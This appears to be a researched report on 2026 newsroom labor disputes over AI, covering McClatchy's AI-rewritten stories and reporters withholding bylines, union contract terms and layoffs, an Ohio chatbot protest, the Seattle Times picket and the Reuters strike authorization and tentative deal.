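An AI rewrite can also lose local context without containing an error. In 2025, staff at the *Tacoma News Tribune* found an AI version of a story about Buddy, a golden retriever who rode in a motorcycle sidecar. Local readers of the original would have understood that Buddy lived in Gig Harbor. The AI version was aimed more at clicks from the wider internet, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

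### Management's case

Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, promoted the CSA at a staff meeting on March 17. He said it could help reporters find new audiences and angles, and that some AI versions had done better than the originals. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," he told the staff.

What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* summarizes a report on a McClatchy town hall at which executives described AI as central to the company's future. Traffic to the AI stories looked promising, and more traffic brings in more advertising, but the subscriber figures were less encouraging.

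Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, told the March meeting that the company owned reporters' work and had every right to reuse it. Copyright law supports her. If a contract did not let reporters remove their bylines, she said, "we're going to use their name". If the contract did allow it, editors could still repurpose the articles, but the reporters would get no credit.

Nelson said the names helped show Google that the stories had "authority", at a time when changes to its search results had greatly reduced publishers' traffic. If he was right, McClatchy loses some of that benefit each time a byline is withheld, but it evidently still publishes the story.

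### The labels at different papers

McClatchy's journalists belong to several regional guilds and cannot bargain as one group, so their rights differ from paper to paper. The table shows the labels that TheWrap and CJR found in April.

| Paper | What determined the byline | Label on the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| *Centre Daily Times* | Company policy, with no union at the time | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
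| *Miami Herald* | A union contract that covers reporters' control over their bylines | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| *Sacramento Bee* | Reporters' use of their right to withhold bylines | "Edited by" an editor, "story produced with AI assistance" |
| *Wichita Eagle* and Raleigh *News & Observer* | Reporters' own choice, according to Vetter | The reporter's byline |

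The *Centre Daily Times* label was accurate because the reporter had done the reporting, but readers could easily assume that she had also written or approved the AI version. The *Herald*'s wording made the division of labor clearer. The *Bee*'s label gave readers an editor to hold responsible, but they had to look up the original article to learn who had reported the story.

Vetter said reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had reworked the AI drafts so heavily that they saw no need to mention AI. She thought a label would play down the "blood, sweat and tears" in their work. That is reasonable when a reporter has largely rewritten a draft, but it relies a lot on management to judge what counts as heavy rewriting. On April 7, McClatchy also stopped automatically adding an AI disclaimer to the CSA's explainers, so staff had to remember to insert one.

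### How the *Bee*'s reporters used their right

The *Bee*'s union, which had ratified a contract with AI terms in February, learned about the CSA on March 20. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the newsroom found out only because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story.

A week later, 31 of the union's 35 members told management that they would withhold their bylines from CSA stories, under a contract term that lets reporters do so in advance as a protest. On April 1, executive editor Chris Fusco confirmed that the paper would leave their names off the stories, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Mills Rodrigo found that management at many other unionized McClatchy papers also honored such refusals and used editors' names instead.

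The byline right worked within days because reporters could use it without proving that the company had done anything wrong. Grievances over notice have been much slower. Unions at the *Bee*, the *Herald* and the *Kansas City Star* and in Idaho and Washington State had filed them by the end of April, under clauses that normally require 30 days' notice. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

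But the right to take their names off stories would not prevent the company from running their sources' accounts through AI, which was one of the reporters' main objections. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the *Bee*'s union, interviews the families of people killed in traffic crashes. She told CJR that she asks them to trust her but also has to explain that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot.

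Withholding a byline could also hurt a reporter's career. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer at the *Idaho Statesman*, said colleagues feared they would fall behind in page views, which managers track, if they kept their names off AI stories. Suppose two reporters each attract 40,000 views a month with their own articles and another 10,000 with AI versions of their work. If managers count only stories with a reporter's byline, a reporter who keeps her name off the AI versions will be credited with 20% fewer views than a colleague who doesn't.

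### Who answers for a mistake

A byline identifies who deserves the credit or blame for a story. McClatchy tells its journalists that the CSA "does not add, change, or invent facts" and that people must review its output before publication.

In April, the *Bee* published an AI version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who later resigned from Congress. One sentence mixed up different accusers' experiences, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The original article's reporters reviewed the AI version and missed the error. The paper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

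Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, described the problem as less serious, saying an editor had thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Neither account quotes the sentence. Editing it without telling readers was defensible if it was merely unclear, but readers should have had a correction if it attributed one woman's experience to another.

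Farmer also said that the paper's journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual". By then the *Bee* had agreed to keep reporters' names off CSA stories, but management could still point to the reporters' review when something went wrong. Withholding a byline protects a reporter's public reputation, but she still has to check the AI version against her notes and answer to her managers for anything she misses.

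Union members at McClatchy's papers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract in the summer, after a strike in the spring. It bars the company from disciplining them for a chatbot's mistakes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. The protection may be weaker for a reporter who has reviewed an AI story, because management could argue that failing to catch the error was her own mistake.

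The negotiations over that contract also give some reason to doubt management's assurances about human review. In January, McClatchy crossed out a sentence that would have required people to direct and review all content created by generative AI, because it wanted the rule to cover only content that AI had "substantially" created. By early April, the two sides had tentatively agreed to require human involvement when AI content relies "substantially" on a reporter's work, Clark told TheWrap. A CSA story would almost always meet that test, since the tool works from articles reporters have already written.

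### The *Centre Daily Times* forms a union

The *Centre Daily Times*, in State College, Pennsylvania, was one of the first papers to test the CSA. Its AI stories carried a generic AI byline at first. In February, McClatchy began putting reporters' names on them, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*.

In late April, a few of the paper's journalists read that colleagues elsewhere in the chain were refusing to put their names on AI summaries, and began to discuss forming a union. Within two weeks, all seven journalists had signed union cards. McClatchy let an independent party check the cards and recognized the union in June. Bargaining began in July, and members ratified a contract in August.

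The NewsGuild-CWA's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract* reports that the contract lets journalists withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty and requires McClatchy to give at least 30 days' notice of a major technological change. The contract covers eight workers and raises wages by at least 7% over three years.

ProPublica's staff negotiated for more than two and a half years to get their first contract. The Pennsylvania journalists could borrow from colleagues at other McClatchy papers, and Jon Sauber, a sports reporter, said that otherwise they probably wouldn't have been halfway done. The AI terms were also fairly easy for McClatchy to accept, because it had agreed to similar ones elsewhere and could keep using the CSA.

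The words "without penalty" could matter as much as the right to withhold a byline. They should stop a manager from disciplining a reporter who uses that right, but it is less clear whether they would protect her from a smaller merit raise if she lost page views as a result.

### The September layoffs

On September 10, a few weeks after the ratification, McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications. The *Centre Daily Times* lost three of its five news reporters, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The union's summary of the contract had mentioned no protection against layoffs.

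Management gave a financial explanation in a memo to staff, saying that consumer revenue had fallen 41% while spending on local news had stayed flat (Patton, 2026, *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*). Farmer wrote that the company had kept investing in local reporters for five years but could not continue where subscribers showed too little interest (Noveck, 2026, *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*).

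The *Bee*'s contract addresses AI layoffs, but Lange said it only prevents AI from "directly" leading to them, which she thought left the company a lot of leeway. As at Ziff Davis, it would be hard to prove that AI caused a layoff, because the CSA cannot attend a council meeting or call a source. McClatchy could still use it to get more stories out of the remaining reporters. The Washington and Idaho contract has a broader ban on replacing union work with AI. Clark, who lost his job in the cuts, told Columbia Journalism Review that the union would quickly go to arbitration if the company tried to fill the gaps with AI.

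### The byline protest in Ohio

Reporters withheld their bylines in other labor disputes before doing so over AI. In 2021, some journalists at the *Toledo Blade* took their names off stories in a dispute over what their union called biased editing. The owner denied the bias but honored their requests, Poynter reported. Staff at the *Indianapolis Star* also withheld their bylines in 2023 while seeking higher pay from Gannett, according to Axios' *IndyStar journalists withhold bylines in contract fight* (2023).

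In October 2026 the same company, by then called USA Today Co., faced a byline protest over AI at two Ohio papers, the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Record-Courier*. The company had recently added DeeperDive, a chatbot that summarizes the papers' coverage, to their websites, and union members objected to it. DeeperDive comes from the advertising company Taboola and first appeared in June 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Locally Sourced Chum* (2025).

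Starting on October 28, the journalists withheld their names for 14 days from stories that featured the chatbot DeeperDive, a period that included the November election. They said the chatbot had invented facts and that its use had broken the company's rule that a person must check computer-generated content before publication. In one instance in October, it replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). The chatbot had presumably taken the reporter's name from the byline.

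The Ohio journalists gave up more in their protest than the *Bee*'s staff did in Sacramento. *Bee* reporters withhold their bylines only from the AI versions of their articles and keep them on the originals. In Ohio, the chatbot, DeeperDive, appeared with the reporters' own articles, so they had to give up credit for work they had written themselves. DeeperDive could stay on the page even without their bylines, so they also demanded that the company pause it.

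USA Today Co. does not appear to have replied publicly to the protest. Publishers have a business reason to add their own chatbots, because outside chatbots already use material from news sites to answer readers' questions. Straight Arrow News' *Say goodbye to print newspapers* describes newsroom chatbots as the industry's response. But an editor cannot check answers that a chatbot writes on demand, so the company would have to change either the tool or its rule for the tool to comply.

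## Seattle Times and Reuters: job guarantees and an averted strike

In contract talks in 2026, the *Seattle Times* agreed that AI would not write stories or interview sources, but it declined to guarantee that AI would not replace newsroom jobs. Its staff picketed over AI and pay on September 30, and neither side appears to have announced a contract since. Journalists at the news agency Reuters voted on November 16 to authorize a strike. Three weeks later, their union reached a tentative agreement that includes 12% raises over three years and new AI guardrails, whose wording is not public.

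### Why copy editors and photographers remained exposed

The Seattle Times Union, part of the NewsGuild, was negotiating for 170 newsroom employees and for workers in marketing, circulation and operations. In early May, The STAND's *Seattle Times* (2026) reported that management had rejected the union's proposals on AI layoffs.

By the day of the picket, the company had accepted the limits on writing and interviewing. The union wanted a guarantee for every newsroom job and said copy editors and photographers still had no protection (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*).

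Reporters do most of the writing and interviewing, while copy editors correct grammar, check names and dates, and often write headlines. The *Seattle Times* could hand much of the copy editors' work to software without letting AI write a story or interview anyone.

Suppose a paper has six copy editors and buys a tool that corrects every story before an editor sees it. After a year, managers decide two people can check the tool's corrections, and they lay off the other four. Reporters wrote every story, so the company has kept its promise. If the contract instead guaranteed that AI would not replace any newsroom job, the union could file a grievance over all four layoffs.

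Photographers could still lose work to AI because a limit on AI writing does not cover pictures. A paper could illustrate a restaurant feature with an AI-generated image instead of sending a photographer. Photographers are probably safer than copy editors, though, because a newspaper cannot present a generated image of a real fire or council meeting as news without deceiving its readers.

Even reporters have only partial protection, because the company might decide it needed fewer of them if AI transcribed their interviews and searched documents. The union and the company could also disagree about what "write stories" means. McClatchy's tool, for example, turns published articles into bulleted summaries, which a publisher could call reformatting rather than writing.

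### The company's reasons

*Seattle Times Journalists Picket Newsroom Over Low Pay* (Pauli, 2026) reports that the *Seattle Times* told its readers it did not want to replace journalists with AI. That statement does not explain why the company refused to put this intention in a contract.

The only other clue comes from the union's social media posts in early May, in which it said management had responded to its layoff proposals with the idea that "journalism doesn't mean journalists". The union called this position inexcusable. It is hard to know what the managers meant without the rest of the conversation, but they may have meant that the company was committed to producing journalism and wanted to decide for itself how many people that required, and in which jobs.

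A publisher could have good reasons to refuse the guarantee even if it had no plans to replace anyone. Once a newsroom uses AI widely, a union could challenge almost any layoff by arguing that software had taken over some of the work. The company might then have to go to arbitration to defend cuts it had made because advertising fell. The union could answer that arbitrators are there to settle such cases, and that it was only asking the company to put in writing what the company had already told readers.

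Some managers have made the broader promise outside a contract. OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, says in its AI policy that it "does not use AI to reduce staffing or replace journalists". The promise not to reduce staffing would cover a copy editor or photographer. But OPB calls the policy a living document, so management could change it.

The STAND supported the union's case with a Reuters Institute survey of people in six countries. On average, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, 43% with human-led news made with some help from AI, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. These figures support the ban on AI-written stories better than they support a job guarantee, because respondents gave their views on how news is produced. A story written by a reporter and copy-edited by software would fall into the 43% category.

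### The September 30 picket

About 60 people, most of them union members, picketed a block from the Seattle Times' new office, according to Seattle Gay News' *Seattle Times employees picket for AI protections and fair wages* (2026). Some carried signs that read "Honk If You Hate AI". They brought a giant inflatable animal, which Seattle Gay News described as a dinosaur and Pauli described as a rat. Pauli called the picket the first big labor action at the Seattle Times in decades.

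Alexandra Yoon-Hendricks, who covers race and equity, told the crowd that everyone in the newsroom deserved "job security against machines", and named page designers, graphic artists and digital producers as well as reporters. Brandon Foster, an editor on the multiplatform desk, argued that nobody could trust AI to have news judgment. Even if he is right, a publisher willing to accept slightly worse editing to save money could still cut copy editors' jobs.

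Pay was the other main issue. The union said the company's latest offer was $48 more per paycheck before taxes, a raise of less than 2% for most workers, while inflation stood at 4.4%. If the paper pays its staff every two weeks, that comes to $1,248 a year. An employee earning $70,000 would need a raise of about $3,080 to keep up with 4.4% inflation. The union also reported that a third of its members spent half their take-home pay on housing, and that a third had taken on extra work outside the newsroom.

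By the start of October, more than 1,600 people had signed the union's petition. No deal, strike authorization vote or new company offer on AI has become public since then.

### The Reuters dispute

The Reuters Guild represents nearly 300 journalists and other media workers in the United States. Its contract expired in December 2025, and by November 2026 it had been bargaining for more than a year.

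Over that time, the Guild filed five charges with the NLRB accusing Reuters of bargaining in bad faith, illegally taking work away from union members and trying to intimidate them, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). The Guild filed one of the charges in June over what it described as threats to journalists, Bryant (2026) reported in *NewsGuild of New York Takes More Legal Action Against Reuters*.

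The union did not list AI among its grounds. The accusation about lost work may refer to managers who report and write stories themselves. The Guild calls them "managers in name only" and said Reuters wanted to let them do union members' work full time.

As at ProPublica, the charges could still have protected strikers from permanent replacement if the NLRB upheld them. That protection would have mattered more at Reuters, because a company has much more reason to hire replacements during a strike with no end date than during a one-day walkout.

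### The AI terms at Reuters

The Guild wanted human oversight of AI-generated content, compensation for members whose jobs AI eliminated, and a share of the profits from licensing their work to AI companies. According to the union, management rejected all three. Management may have offered weaker versions, since the Guild complained that it had rejected "adequate" oversight and refused "reasonable" compensation.

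The Guild's public list did not include a ban on AI layoffs like the one ProPublica's staff had sought. Its demand for compensation was closer to the extra severance that ProPublica's management had offered instead.

Human oversight is a harder rule to follow at a news agency than at a magazine, because many of the agency's customers pay for speed. An AI tool might draft a headline about a large company's quarterly profits within a second of their release, but an editor might need 20 seconds to check the figure. By then, traders could have read the news from a competitor. But if the agency publishes without a check and the tool has confused a quarterly loss with an annual one, traders may buy or sell on false information. A contract could allow automatic headlines for a few standard figures and require an editor to check everything else.

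The licensing demand raises a different problem at Reuters than at the New York Times. A news agency earns much of its money by selling its work to other organizations, so management could argue that licensing already funds salaries and that an AI company is just another customer. The Guild could reply that AI companies, unlike newspapers that print Reuters stories, may use the work to build products that compete with Reuters journalists.

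### The vote to authorize a strike

Nearly 96% of the unit took part in the one-day vote on November 16. Roughly 270 of them (94%) voted yes, and fewer than 20 voted no.

Support was much broader than in 2022, when Reuters journalists also authorized a strike. Turnout that year was 80%, and 81% of those voting said yes (Roush, 2022, *Reuters journalists support union to authorize a strike*), so about 65% of the whole unit voted for a strike, compared with about 90% in 2026.

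The 2026 vote also threatened a longer strike. Reuters staff had walked out for 24 hours in 2022, but an open-ended strike would have been their first since 1980 (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*). The union pointed out that readers were relying on Reuters to cover a new Congress, a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates and the holiday shopping season. News of an interest-rate decision is of little use to customers the next morning, whereas they can wait a day for an investigation.

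### The tentative agreement of December 7

The two sides reached a deal on Monday, December 7, before any strike began. Besides the raises and the AI guardrails, it includes new fairness standards for discretionary pay and protections for workers on visas, according to *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (Lindsay, 2026). The table compares these terms with the Guild's account of management's position in November.

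| Issue | Management's position in November, according to the Guild | Tentative agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI content | Rejected the Guild's proposal | New AI guardrails, with wording not public |
| Compensation for jobs lost to AI | Refused what the Guild considered reasonable | Unclear whether the guardrails cover it |
| Share of AI licensing profits | Refused | Not among the main terms reported |
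| General raises | Below inflation, even with merit pay included | 12% over three years |
| Merit pay | Wanted to tie a large part of annual raises to ratings | New standards for fairness in discretionary pay |
| Managers doing union work | Wanted no limits | Not among the main terms reported |

"Guardrails" could mean almost anything from a discussion committee to a rule that an editor must approve every AI-generated story, but the word suggests limits on how Reuters uses AI more than payments to staff. The Guild would probably have publicized winning a share of licensing profits, because the Times Guild has been seeking one since January.

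Members were due to hold a ratification vote on Tuesday, December 8, according to *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal* (Roush, 2026). No result is public yet.

### How much the strike threat achieved

Scott DiSavino, an energy correspondent who chairs the unit, attributed the deal to members' solidarity, "including preparing for a potential strike". A union leader has an obvious reason to say this just before a ratification vote, but the timing supports him. After more than a year of bargaining without a deal, the two sides reached one 21 days after the strike vote. They might have settled around then anyway, especially if they were already close in private, but the threat probably sped things up.

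The threat's effect on the terms is harder to judge. The Guild said in November that management's pay offer fell short of actual and forecast inflation. National inflation was then close to 4%. Three equal raises totaling 12% would be slightly less than 4% a year, so the final figure roughly matches inflation at that rate and was probably better than the earlier offer. Members' pay could still lag inflation if the raises do not make up for the year they worked under the expired contract.

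The merit-pay result looks more like a compromise. Reuters apparently kept some discretionary pay, while the Guild won standards for how managers award it.

There is much less evidence about what the threat achieved on AI, because neither management's last AI offer before November 16 nor the text of the guardrails is public, so the two can't be compared. If Reuters had already offered a weak oversight rule, the union might have accepted it in December in return for better raises.

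In 2022, a large majority was also willing to strike over slow bargaining and two years without a raise, which suggests that AI was not essential to the 2026 threat. AI may help explain why support was higher in 2026, but so may the disputes over merit pay and managers doing union work. An employer facing a strike over several issues can make the smallest set of concessions that will prevent it, and might leave out the AI terms that members wanted most.

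Journalists in Skagit County, Washington, accepted a modest AI clause even though they had a credible strike threat. After a three-day walkout in July, they were ready to begin an indefinite strike, Fletcher reported. They won raises of 2% a year and a $20 minimum wage, and voted unanimously for the contract even though it leaves the owner free to change its AI rules.
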